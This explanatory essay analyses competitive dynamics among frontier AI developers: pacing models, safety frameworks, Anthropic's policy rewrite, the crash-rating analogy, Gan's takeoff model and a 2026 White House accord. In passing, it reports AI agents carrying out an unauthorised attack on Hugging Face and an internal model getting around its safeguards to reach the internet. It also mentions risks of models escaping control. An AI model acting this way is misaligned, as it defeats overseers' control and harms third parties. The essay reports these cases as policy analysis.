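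There is a second cutoff at $(1-g)\alpha$. A firm that is ahead of a racing rival can slow down to the threshold for a while, which gives up growth of $(1-g)\alpha$ but avoids a hazard of $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is above this cutoff, slowing down is worthwhile even if the rival keeps racing. Pacing is then still an equilibrium, but it is no longer an equilibrium for both firms to race at all times.

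Between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. If the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable.

In one of their examples, $\alpha$ is 2, $\beta$ is 1 and $g$ is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. For every unit of current profit, two tied firms each get a total value of 0.40 if both pace and about 0.34 if both race, so both prefer pacing. But a firm with a small lead can't get this result by slowing down on its own. If its rival never slows, the leader gets 0.3396 from pacing until the rival catches up and then racing, compared with 0.3448 from racing at once.

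The same two firms, with the same technology and risk, can therefore end up racing or pacing depending on what each expects of the other. Firms that race in this middle range may not want to race, and stopping them doesn't take heavy fines. In much of the range, pacing holds if each firm expects the other to respond to any breach by racing forever, so a credible agreement that both can monitor might be enough. Below the lower cutoff, each firm would gain by breaking an agreement, so it would fail without penalties.

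### How high is a high hazard?

Firms can tolerate a high risk of disaster in this model. Suppose racing together would raise both firms' profits by 20% a year, the safety threshold rises half as fast as a racing firm's capability, and the hazard is constant. The firms would then pace only if racing carried more than about a 9% chance of disaster each year. They would accept smaller risks because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms bore any of society's losses, which is the second of the four conditions.

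Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain because a firm that stays at the threshold gives up less growth. If the threshold in the same example rose at 90% of full speed, the firms would pace at any annual risk above about 2%. But when the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as capability, so safety research alone may not stop firms from expecting each other to race.

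A higher hazard also favours pacing. Patience does too when the hazard grows with distance, because patient firms give more weight to the greater dangers later in a race. Existing systems above the threshold remain dangerous during a pause, so firms that are far above it face a long and risky wait for safety to catch up. They may prefer to keep racing, which is an argument for slowing down early.

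The model leaves out several obstacles. There are only two firms, no new ones can enter, and safety spending doesn't make the threshold rise faster. Both firms also know where the threshold is and how the hazard grows above it, so they never disagree about risk.

### Why hidden capabilities make restraint harder

AI companies often use models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not know how far ahead they are. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it, and a firm sees its rival's progress only when the lag is over.

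A firm that secretly races can build a lead during the lag before its rival finds out. The rival then races too, but it can't close the gap because both firms are at full speed, so the cheating firm keeps its lead until a disaster happens. A longer lag produces a larger lead, and in much of the middle range pacing breaks down when the lag is too long.

In the earlier example with a constant hazard of 0.9, their formula implies that pacing is sustainable if firms see each other's progress with a lag of up to about 0.61 units of time. One unit is the time a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability. If the hazard is 0.6, the longest tolerable lag is only about 0.09 units, so firms facing moderate danger need to see each other's progress almost immediately.

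If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, firms cannot sustain pacing, however short the lag. If it is above the upper cutoff, they can sustain pacing at any lag, although both could still race.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag. They give the example of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Companies would benefit from committing to this openness, because each could then slow down with less fear that its rival was secretly racing.

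### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. One is high trust, the belief that other companies will also be careful. A company can earn trust by being open about its plans and actions. The other four factors change the payoffs, which reduces how much trust a company needs to cooperate.

The table applies each of those four to the game with a 20% risk of disaster, where a developer pauses if it thinks its rival is more than 44% likely to pause. The last column gives the new threshold when the relevant payoff changes by 0.5.

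| Factor | Example in AI | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared upside: more to gain if everyone is careful | Customers pay more for systems they know are safe | 35% |
| Low exposure: less to lose by being the only careful one | The winner agrees to share its gains | 23% |
| Low advantage: less to gain by being the only careless one | Fines and liability take away the profit from skipping tests | 35% |
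| Shared downside: more to lose if everyone is careless | Customers stop buying when no company's system is safe | 23% |

Shared downside gives rival developers a reason to slow down only if a company can avoid the loss by being careful. Customers who reject unsafe products may still buy from the one company whose product is safe. A catastrophe hits careful and careless companies alike, so it doesn't give them that reason.

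To address the danger of a close race, OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Askell and colleagues warn that an agreement to develop AI responsibly may be too vague for anyone to tell who has broken it.

### What developers said in 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They described companies and countries as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. One version lists 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By September there were 1,386.

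The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the statement doesn't call for a pause. Some of its supporters have doubts about pacing. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps make the possible need to coordinate common knowledge, meaning that people know about it and know that others do too.

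Common knowledge is valuable in a stag hunt, but the signatures are poor evidence of whether the developers are in one. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also prefer that everyone slow down, and could sign the same statement while planning to race until somebody stopped it.

On 12 September, Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve AI models. His two reasons, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, were that AI was increasingly helping to build better AI and that OpenAI's agents had carried out an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He proposed that each company give independent evaluators ongoing access, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and that governments seek cooperation with authoritarian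 states where feasible.

According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, he didn't think a slowdown made much sense in 2023 because models weren't yet capable of serious deception or cyberattacks. That fits the theory, in which a firm favours pacing once it believes the hazard is high enough, but it is only one person's account of why he changed his mind.

The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace in nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised to give evaluators the same kind of access. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the "right path forward" and connected it to his own proposal for an industry standards body, which would test models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown. Elon Musk of xAI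 also backed Amodei.

Altman's promise about evaluators is the most useful of these replies, because evaluators could reveal whether a rival is secretly racing. Keeping it would also require less sacrifice than slowing down. The endorsements themselves don't specify a maximum pace of development, so it would be hard to show that anyone had broken them.

Product launches continued in October. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* lists a new version of Anthropic's low-cost Claude Haiku model and a new ChatGPT interface, both on 7 October. Neither launch shows that the companies broke their word, since a company can sell cheaper models and better interfaces without advancing the frontier.

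### What developers did alone

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The delay was a real setback for OpenAI, but it is weak evidence about cooperation, because a company that can't contain its own system has good reason to stop and fix it whatever its rivals are doing.

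Anthropic's decision in November is a better test, because the company said no incident had prompted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general release of new ones, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

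Amodei described the delays as costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Investors didn't seem to mind, as Anthropic's share price rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. But the shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and there were rumours that weekend of a major technical breakthrough at the company, so we can't conclude from the rise that investors reward restraint.

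In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leading firm may pause like this because it expects its rival to pace after catching up, or because the hazard is so high that a short pause is worthwhile even if the rival keeps racing. Anthropic may also have needed six weeks for security work anyway, or have wanted the publicity. The delay was too short and too recent to tell these explanations apart. OpenAI's leaders published their own essay the same day, proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, but Lotz reports no matching delay.

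Pacing is harder to sustain if a company stops releasing models but keeps training better ones, because its rivals then know less about its progress. Anthropic's delay covered both training and release, so it avoids part of this problem. Evaluators could reduce the problem further by telling rivals how capable the unreleased models are.

### What depended on rivals

Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants lawmakers to make every company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long. He presents the shorter wait as an experiment and a first step, so competition may not explain the whole difference. The stag-hunt argument would lead us to expect a company to ask for a stricter common rule than it adopts alone, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma could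 ask for the same thing.

Some of those who would have to agree to a slowdown don't accept that the risk justifies it, or don't trust the people proposing it. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and protect American dominance. In December, AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), summarising an Axios report, said that the White House adviser David Sacks had dismissed Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control.

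People who take the danger seriously also disagree with each other. Amodei argues that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. So two companies could both keep a promise to stay within safe limits and still develop AI at very different speeds.

Alberto thinks Chinese developers are far enough behind that American companies could slow down without losing their lead. If he is right, a few American companies could start slowing down without a treaty and try to get one before Chinese developers caught up.

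## Competing on safety

Anthropic (2026) explains that it hoped its first safety policy, published in 2023, would start a race to the top. The claim is that after one developer adopts a safety practice, its rivals lose more by not adopting it than by adopting it.

In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, two developers get 3 each if both take care and 2 each if both cut corners. If only one cuts corners, it gets 4 and its careful rival gets 1. Suppose some customers leave a careless developer when a careful one is available, which lowers the careless developer's payoff by 1.5. A developer that cuts corners alone now gets 2.5, less than the 3 it would get by taking care as its rival does. If one developer takes care first and the other sees this, the other will do the same, and both will get 3.

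These customers penalize a developer for cutting corners only if its rival is careful. If both cut corners, customers have nowhere better to go, and the payoff of the first to take care drops from 2 to 1 until its rival follows. That risk disappears if the customers who leave B go to A and A gains the 1.5 that B loses. Being careful alone then yields 2.5, so care is the better choice whatever the other developer does.

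### Who has to notice

A careless developer could also lose recruits, its reputation or its influence over regulation. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that a company known for safety may attract customers and talented staff more easily, suffer less when something goes wrong, and have more say in how governments regulate it. These benefits depend on different groups, such as customers, recruits and regulators, noticing different things about the company.

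For developers to compete on safety, customers have to be able to compare products before they buy, and to care about the difference. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Within days its app was at the top of Apple's download charts, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. But customers can notice a public dispute with the Pentagon much more easily than a careful test for bioweapons risk. The Pentagon was a customer too, and it cut its use of Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks.

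Recruits are often better judges of safety work than customers, and they see more of it once they join. Before then, they rely mostly on the company's promises and on what current and former staff are free to tell them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public.

A company's reputation benefits from its care only when the public sees a less careful rival fail and knows which company was responsible. If the company's own precautions prevent a disaster, the public doesn't see what they achieved.

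Regulators need to see only that a safety practice exists and that a company can afford it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that it is much easier for regulation to require what developers already do than something nobody does yet. He bases this on his own policy discussions. If he is right, one developer's voluntary practice can become a rule that rivals must follow, even if no buyer asks about it.

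### Crash ratings for new cars

Competition on safety seems to have worked in the car industry. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) began publishing independent crash-test results in 1997 with support from several European governments.

According to the AA, a British motoring organisation, Euro NCAP originally put each car through a frontal crash and a side crash, in which a trolley with a deformable barrier hit the driver's door at 30 mph. It combined the results into a rating of up to four stars for how well the car protected the people inside. It rated pedestrian safety separately, using laboratory tests of the bonnet and bumper. Buyers could use the stars to compare cars without knowing anything about engineering.

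The first batch was seven superminis. The Ford Fiesta did best, with three stars. The Rover 100 got one, and Rover stopped selling it a few months later. Manufacturers attacked the tests and claimed that no car could ever get four stars.

Five months later, the Volvo S40 proved the manufacturers wrong by getting four stars. It was the only one of 13 family cars to do so, according to Euro NCAP (1997). *The high road to disaster*, in The Independent, reported that five of the others got three. Five months is too short to design a car, so Volvo had presumably done most of the work before anyone published a rating.

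Renault is better evidence that the ratings changed how companies built cars. According to Evo's *Euro NCAP turns 20*, Renault was disappointed with three stars for its Laguna and made safety a priority for later models. A new Megane got four stars. Euro NCAP raised the maximum to five, and in June 2001 a new Laguna became the first car to earn it, according to the European Commission. The Renault Modus, a supermini, earned five stars in November 2004, after some people had suggested that was too much to expect of a car in that class.

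Matthew Avery, who has been involved with Euro NCAP since it began, said in What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests* that manufacturers started competing for five stars after the Laguna's success. In *NCAP stars lose their sparkle*, Weaver called the top rating a "passport to increased sales" but also asked how reliable the tests were. By 2007, new cars typically got five stars.

Once every car gets the same rating, the rating no longer gives carmakers a reason to improve, so Euro NCAP has had to keep making its tests harder. In 2017 it was planning to test whether cars could detect and avoid cyclists.

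The number of injuries the ratings prevented is harder to estimate. eDriving's *Euro NCAP crash tests helped save more than 78,000 lives since 1997* repeats a figure from the programme's 20th anniversary. That figure doesn't separate the effect of competition for stars from the effects of other changes over those 20 years, including changes in roads, driving laws and emergency medicine.

### Why AI models are harder to rate

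Euro NCAP sets the barrier and speed for its car crash tests, whereas AI developers mostly design their own safety tests and decide what counts as passing, although they compete on shared leaderboards for capability. Even honest results can be hard to interpret. Anthropic found that some of its models had clearly come close to its danger thresholds, but it couldn't tell whether they had crossed them. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low, though passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high.

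AI also differs from cars in who gets hurt. Manufacturers competed for stars that measured the safety of the people inside the car, usually the buyer and the buyer's family. When Euro NCAP assessed pedestrian protection, no vehicle scored more than two points, according to Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests*, which suggests that manufacturers hadn't been designing cars with pedestrians in mind. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would, like pedestrians, be harmed by a product someone else chose. Customers who choose a safer AI model therefore bear all the disadvantages of that choice but get only a tiny share of the benefit.

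Road accidents are frequent enough that engineers can check whether a car that does well in the laboratory also protects people on the road. Nobody can check a test for bioweapons risk this way. The nearest substitute is an experiment, such as the laboratory trial Anthropic supported to measure how much AI helps people with practical biology. The trial's results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

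The comparison with cars is closer for faults that users notice, such as unreliable answers, so a race to the top is more plausible on those faults than on catastrophic risk.

### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic's main evidence for a race to the top is the spread of safety frameworks, documents in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it will look for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. The dates below come from Williams and colleagues, except those for xAI, which come from Brittney Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies.

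| Developer | First framework | Months after Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 0 |
| OpenAI | Late 2023 | 3 or fewer |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 |
| Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | February 2025 | 17 |
| xAI | Draft in February 2025, fuller version in August 2025 | 17 for the draft, 23 for the fuller version |

By October 2025, Williams and colleagues had counted thirteen organisations with a safety framework, including the Shanghai AI Lab but not DeepSeek. Anthropic writes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed it "within a few months", but Google DeepMind took longer than that suggests. Two years is also a long time in this field. Language models were essentially chat programs when Anthropic wrote its policy, but by early 2026 they could use computers and carry out long tasks on their own.

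Commitments to governments may explain much of the spread of safety frameworks. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, the major US developers promised world leaders that they would maintain safety frameworks and keep to them. The deadline was February 2025, and Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published theirs that month. The timing looks more like a response to the deadline than to fear of losing customers to Anthropic. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) also argues that companies under similar regulatory pressure could have arrived at similar frameworks independently.

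Alternatively, the companies may have got the idea from the same people. Karnofsky worked with METR to develop and pitch such policies in 2023, before he joined Anthropic.

These explanations are compatible with a race to the top. It was easier for governments to ask for frameworks in Seoul because a few companies already had them, so Anthropic's example may have influenced other companies through regulators rather than customers. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frameworks from frontier developers. OpenAI's quick response is the best evidence for direct imitation, but the timing alone doesn't prove that OpenAI was copying Anthropic.

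Copying another company's safeguards would mean more than copying its documents, because safeguards cost money and annoy some users. Anthropic cites its classifiers as an example of safeguards that others have copied. These programs screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content, and Anthropic built them to stop people from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. Some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers for biological weapons.

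### When a rival's carelessness becomes an excuse

Competition can also work against safety within these frameworks. According to Williams and colleagues, at least six of the thirteen organisations refer, explicitly or implicitly, to how much risk their models add beyond the risk from models competitors have already released.

Under the clause OpenAI introduced in April 2025, it may weaken its safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities but no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change won't meaningfully raise overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

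Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". In October 2024 it extended this exception to cases where a rival had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted them. It deleted that line in September but may still relax its security if similar models elsewhere are less well protected. Meta puts a model in its most serious risk category only if a disaster wouldn't happen without that particular model. Microsoft and Amazon measure how much risk a model adds to what is already available, though Amazon may or may not count rivals' models.

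If a terrorist can already get help from one unprotected model, protecting a second may achieve little. But as Williams and colleagues explain, that holds only if the terrorist knows about the unprotected model, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing from using both. It doesn't hold for accidents, which become more common as more people use unsafe models. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second one like it could double the risk.

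A developer also has to know how capable and how well protected its rival's model is, when it often doesn't know this about its own. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

Small increases in risk can also add up. If five developers in turn weaken their safeguards, and each raises the total risk by 10%, each can truthfully call its own contribution small, but the total ends up 61% higher. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer limits how far it can weaken its safeguards, but that limit still depends on the least careful developer. Fear of lawsuits might deter companies from weakening their safeguards, since a company that has already recognised a danger and guarded against it would struggle to claim later that the harm was unforeseeable.

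### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic built its original policy on if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, the company had to have stricter safeguards ready or pause development and deployment. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. In May 2025 it activated ASL-3, which includes the classifiers against chemical and biological weapons. It left the higher levels largely undefined.

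On 24 February 2026 Anthropic, which had hoped to start a race to the top, rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause. Its stated reason is a collective action problem, the same argument that is made for a race to the bottom. Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on every developer, so if a careful one pauses while the others carry on, the least careful set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

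Another of Anthropic's reasons was that a single company may be unable to meet the higher standards at all. The research organisation RAND considers it currently impossible to secure a model against the most capable state hackers. Karnofsky adds that under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed the next threshold would have forced a damaging slowdown, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models fell short. He doesn't believe the company made unreasonable calls. But outsiders have less reason to trust a company's test results if its promises mean that an honest result would do it serious harm.

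In place of the pause, Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals, which are not binding, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It kept its existing safeguards. It also made three commitments that depend on its competitors:

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
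- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic used to begin with strict safeguards, which it could relax if rivals were lax, and now begins with weaker ones, which it will strengthen if rivals are strict or if it has a clear lead. The promise to copy better safeguards is a written commitment to a race to the top, since a rival can raise Anthropic's standards by raising its own. The promise to delay alongside careful rivals is closer to the stag hunt, since a single careless or secretive competitor would keep it from applying.

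Karnofsky doubts that a pause would have influenced anyone. He thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning, and he doesn't expect any frontier company to slow down significantly by itself because of such a policy. Anthropic hasn't ruled out a pause, and writes that it would strongly consider one to make its models safer even where none of the three commitments applies.

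Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to think it was better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't have honoured. They had already thought a pause was unlikely. They still worry that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing similar reports.

Other people felt misled. A commenter on Karnofsky's essay recalls Anthropic employees insisting more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another writes that people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in such complaints but that he had seen few specifics. If the complaints are accurate, the promise helped Anthropic recruit, and dropping it will make the next promise less persuasive.

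### Promises kept and broken

Anthropic's best example of a promise kept is its ASL-3 safeguards, which it applied even though it wasn't sure that its model had crossed the threshold. Karnofsky believes the company would never have made its models so hard to misuse for weapons without something like the policy, because the work involved many departments with other priorities. He is less sure that it was worth the effort. This is an insider's account, but it is specific about what changed.

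Gallagher describes several cases in which companies bent or broke their own rules:

- xAI set a clear limit in August 2025. It would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and explained that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.
- OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and classed it as a high cybersecurity risk. Gallagher argues that this should have triggered safeguards against misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against what the developer intended. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were only for models that could also act independently for long periods. It had no robust way to test for that ability.
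- Google updated the Deep Think mode of its Gemini 3 model in the same month. The score on a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-2 rose to 84.6%, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new evaluations after a material increase in performance, but the company at first pointed to those it had done on the older model. It later said it had done more, without publishing them at the time.

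The Midas Project looks for violations, so we can't use its record to estimate how often companies keep their word. OpenAI and Google also dispute that they broke their rules. Crash testing leaves less room for such disputes, because a car company can't raise its rating by reinterpreting the scale.

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with it. Gallagher complains that this document is much thinner than the company's voluntary policy. A regulator can therefore require companies to publish a framework and still leave each one to decide how strict its framework is.

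Defenders of the race to the top accept that the frameworks are uneven, but reply that without this competition they might not exist, and that critics can now press companies to keep their promises and improve them. xAI's case gives this argument some support, since Gallagher could accuse the company of breaking its limit only because it had published one. By her account, its later Grok 4.1 Thinking model came in just below that limit. Companies also criticise each other. Noam Brown of OpenAI, for example, publicly faulted Anthropic's tests of whether its models could automate AI research. Karnofsky hopes outsiders will compare companies' risk reports, so that a good report from one puts pressure on the rest.

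That pressure is weakest on companies that don't mind criticism, and one such company can cause a catastrophe. Karnofsky agrees that "we can't leave this up to the companies". Anthropic now writes that the best way to put its industry-wide recommendations into practice is probably for third parties to decide which frontier developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

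## Rules that bind every developer

If developers can't rely on each other's restraint, a rule could hold them all to the same standard. It could limit how fast they advance, require outside audits of their safety work, or make them pay for the harm they cause. A recent economic model roughly estimates how much some of these measures might achieve.

### Three developers and a takeoff

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan follows three developers through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer uses a fixed 5% of its computing power for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers.

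A catastrophe in this model means a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over an AI system. Moving fast makes a catastrophe more likely because the developer knows less about safety when it reaches each level of capability. But a slower developer spends more months running models that are already dangerous. With Gan's numbers, the safety knowledge gained by moving slowly outweighs the risk from those extra months.

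Two forces make developers go faster than they would if they chose one speed together. The first is a contest for a prize worth half of the industry's final value. Arriving early raises a developer's chance of winning from one third, if all three developers are level, to 55%, if its two rivals are both a year behind. The second is what Gan calls the hazard externality. A catastrophe at any developer wipes out the value of all three, but each developer counts only its own loss when deciding how fast to go.

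Gan measures both forces by asking how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a developer accepts it. For each of $N$ racing developers, the reduction has to be at least

$$r + (N-1)r + \kappa(N-1)\pi.$$

The first term is the ordinary cost of waiting, with $r$ set at 0.25% a month. The middle term is the hazard externality. The last is the contest, where $\pi$ is the prize's share of the industry's value and $\kappa$ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning. With three developers, $\pi = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 0.075$, the terms are 0.25%, 0.5% and 7.5%, or about 8.3% in total. (A reduction of 1% means lowering the cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly hazards, by 0.01.)

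Under a common rule, only the first term remains, because no developer gains a head start when all of them delay together. The rule also reflects the losses of all three developers. They would jointly accept any month of delay that lowers the hazard by more than 0.25%, whereas in a race each refuses a month that would lower it by 8%.

The table gives the results. The lengths of about 20 and 37 months follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

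| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One developer slows to the common-rule share, and its rivals respond | 0.06% for one, 35% for its rivals | 69 months for one, about 20 for its rivals | 57% |
| A common rule that may delay arrival by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
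| A race in which each developer counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| A race in which speed doesn't help to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A developer that slows down alone achieves only 27% of what the same restraint would achieve as a common rule. Its rivals slow down a little, finishing in about 20 months instead of 18. With these numbers, they wouldn't respond at all to a slight slowdown, and if the prize were smaller, they would respond to one by speeding up. This result is less hopeful than that of the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which one firm's convincing commitment slows the others.

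The 69-month figure needs some care because at 0.06%, developers have almost stopped capability research, and the takeoff finishes only because their computing power doubles every six months. A government that could hold developers back for just one year would lower the risk from 75% to 47%, a large improvement but still far above 6%.

The contest and the hazard externality both add to the danger. Removing only the contest closes 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule, and removing only the externality closes 61%. The two figures add up to more than 100% because each force strengthens the other. A developer that ignores two thirds of the losses gives three times as much weight to anything it gains from speed, including a better chance at the prize. If we average over the two orders in which the forces can be removed, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap.

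### Where the numbers come from

Gan describes the inputs as a scenario, not as estimates. The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing developers would devote half their computing power to capability, then sets the strength of the contest to produce that result. The contest therefore accounts for whatever the other terms can't explain. If developers devote that much to capability for some other reason, such as a belief that the danger is small, the model will wrongly attribute it to the contest.

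The conclusions also depend on how dangerous a full-speed takeoff would be. If the chance of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, and the contest's average share of the gap falls to 44%. Surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10%, but they don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so the matching figure for Gan's model should be higher. Below about 12%, no contest, however strong or weak, makes spending 50% of computing power on capability an equilibrium, because the other two terms are enough to push developers past it. Developers would then race even if speed won them nothing. A common rule would still slow them down, because at a 10% risk and 50% spending on capability, a month of delay lowers the hazard by 0.63%, which is more than the 0.25% the rule requires.

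The risk also depends on how many developers are racing. In Gan's baseline, it is 53% with two and 81% with four or five. The common rule is the one that suits the developers best, because the model leaves out the customers who would wait longer for better AI and the bystanders a catastrophe would harm.

### Safety quotas and open publication

A government might find it easier to require safety research than to limit speed. If it made every developer use 25% of its computing power for safety, five times the baseline, the risk would fall only from 75% to about 54%. Safer development makes speed less dangerous, so developers would respond by raising the share they use for capability from 50% to 75%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower the risk to about 4%.

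That response is probably exaggerated. A developer that puts 25% into safety and 75% into capability has nothing left for customers, which doesn't matter in the model because serving customers earns nothing there. A real company needs the revenue, so it couldn't offset the quota as freely. Even with the exaggeration, the quota lowers the risk slightly more than one developer's near-total restraint does.

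Requiring every developer to publish its capability findings immediately would work differently. All three would advance together, so no one could get ahead and the contest would disappear. The hazard externality would disappear too, because each developer's research would contribute a third of everyone's progress and a third of the hazard, so each would weigh the whole benefit of speed against the whole danger. Gan finds that developers would choose the same pace as under a common rule, without anyone setting a limit.

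This requires complete and immediate publication. If the developer that made a discovery delays, it has a head start until it publishes, and any research it keeps secret gives it a reason to speed up again. Foreign developers could also read the findings. The model covers only accidents and loss of control, so it also leaves out what a terrorist might do with published research. Open publication is more useful for explaining why developers race than as a policy.

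### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the text at length. Each company promised four layers of control:

- internal monitoring of its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking
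- an internal team to check that the monitoring works
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that problems get fixed

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, although it says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". It doesn't cover companies that didn't sign, such as Microsoft, Amazon and DeepSeek.

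Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each developer can still choose its own speed and still gains as much from arriving early. Turning the four layers into law would make them binding but wouldn't change this.

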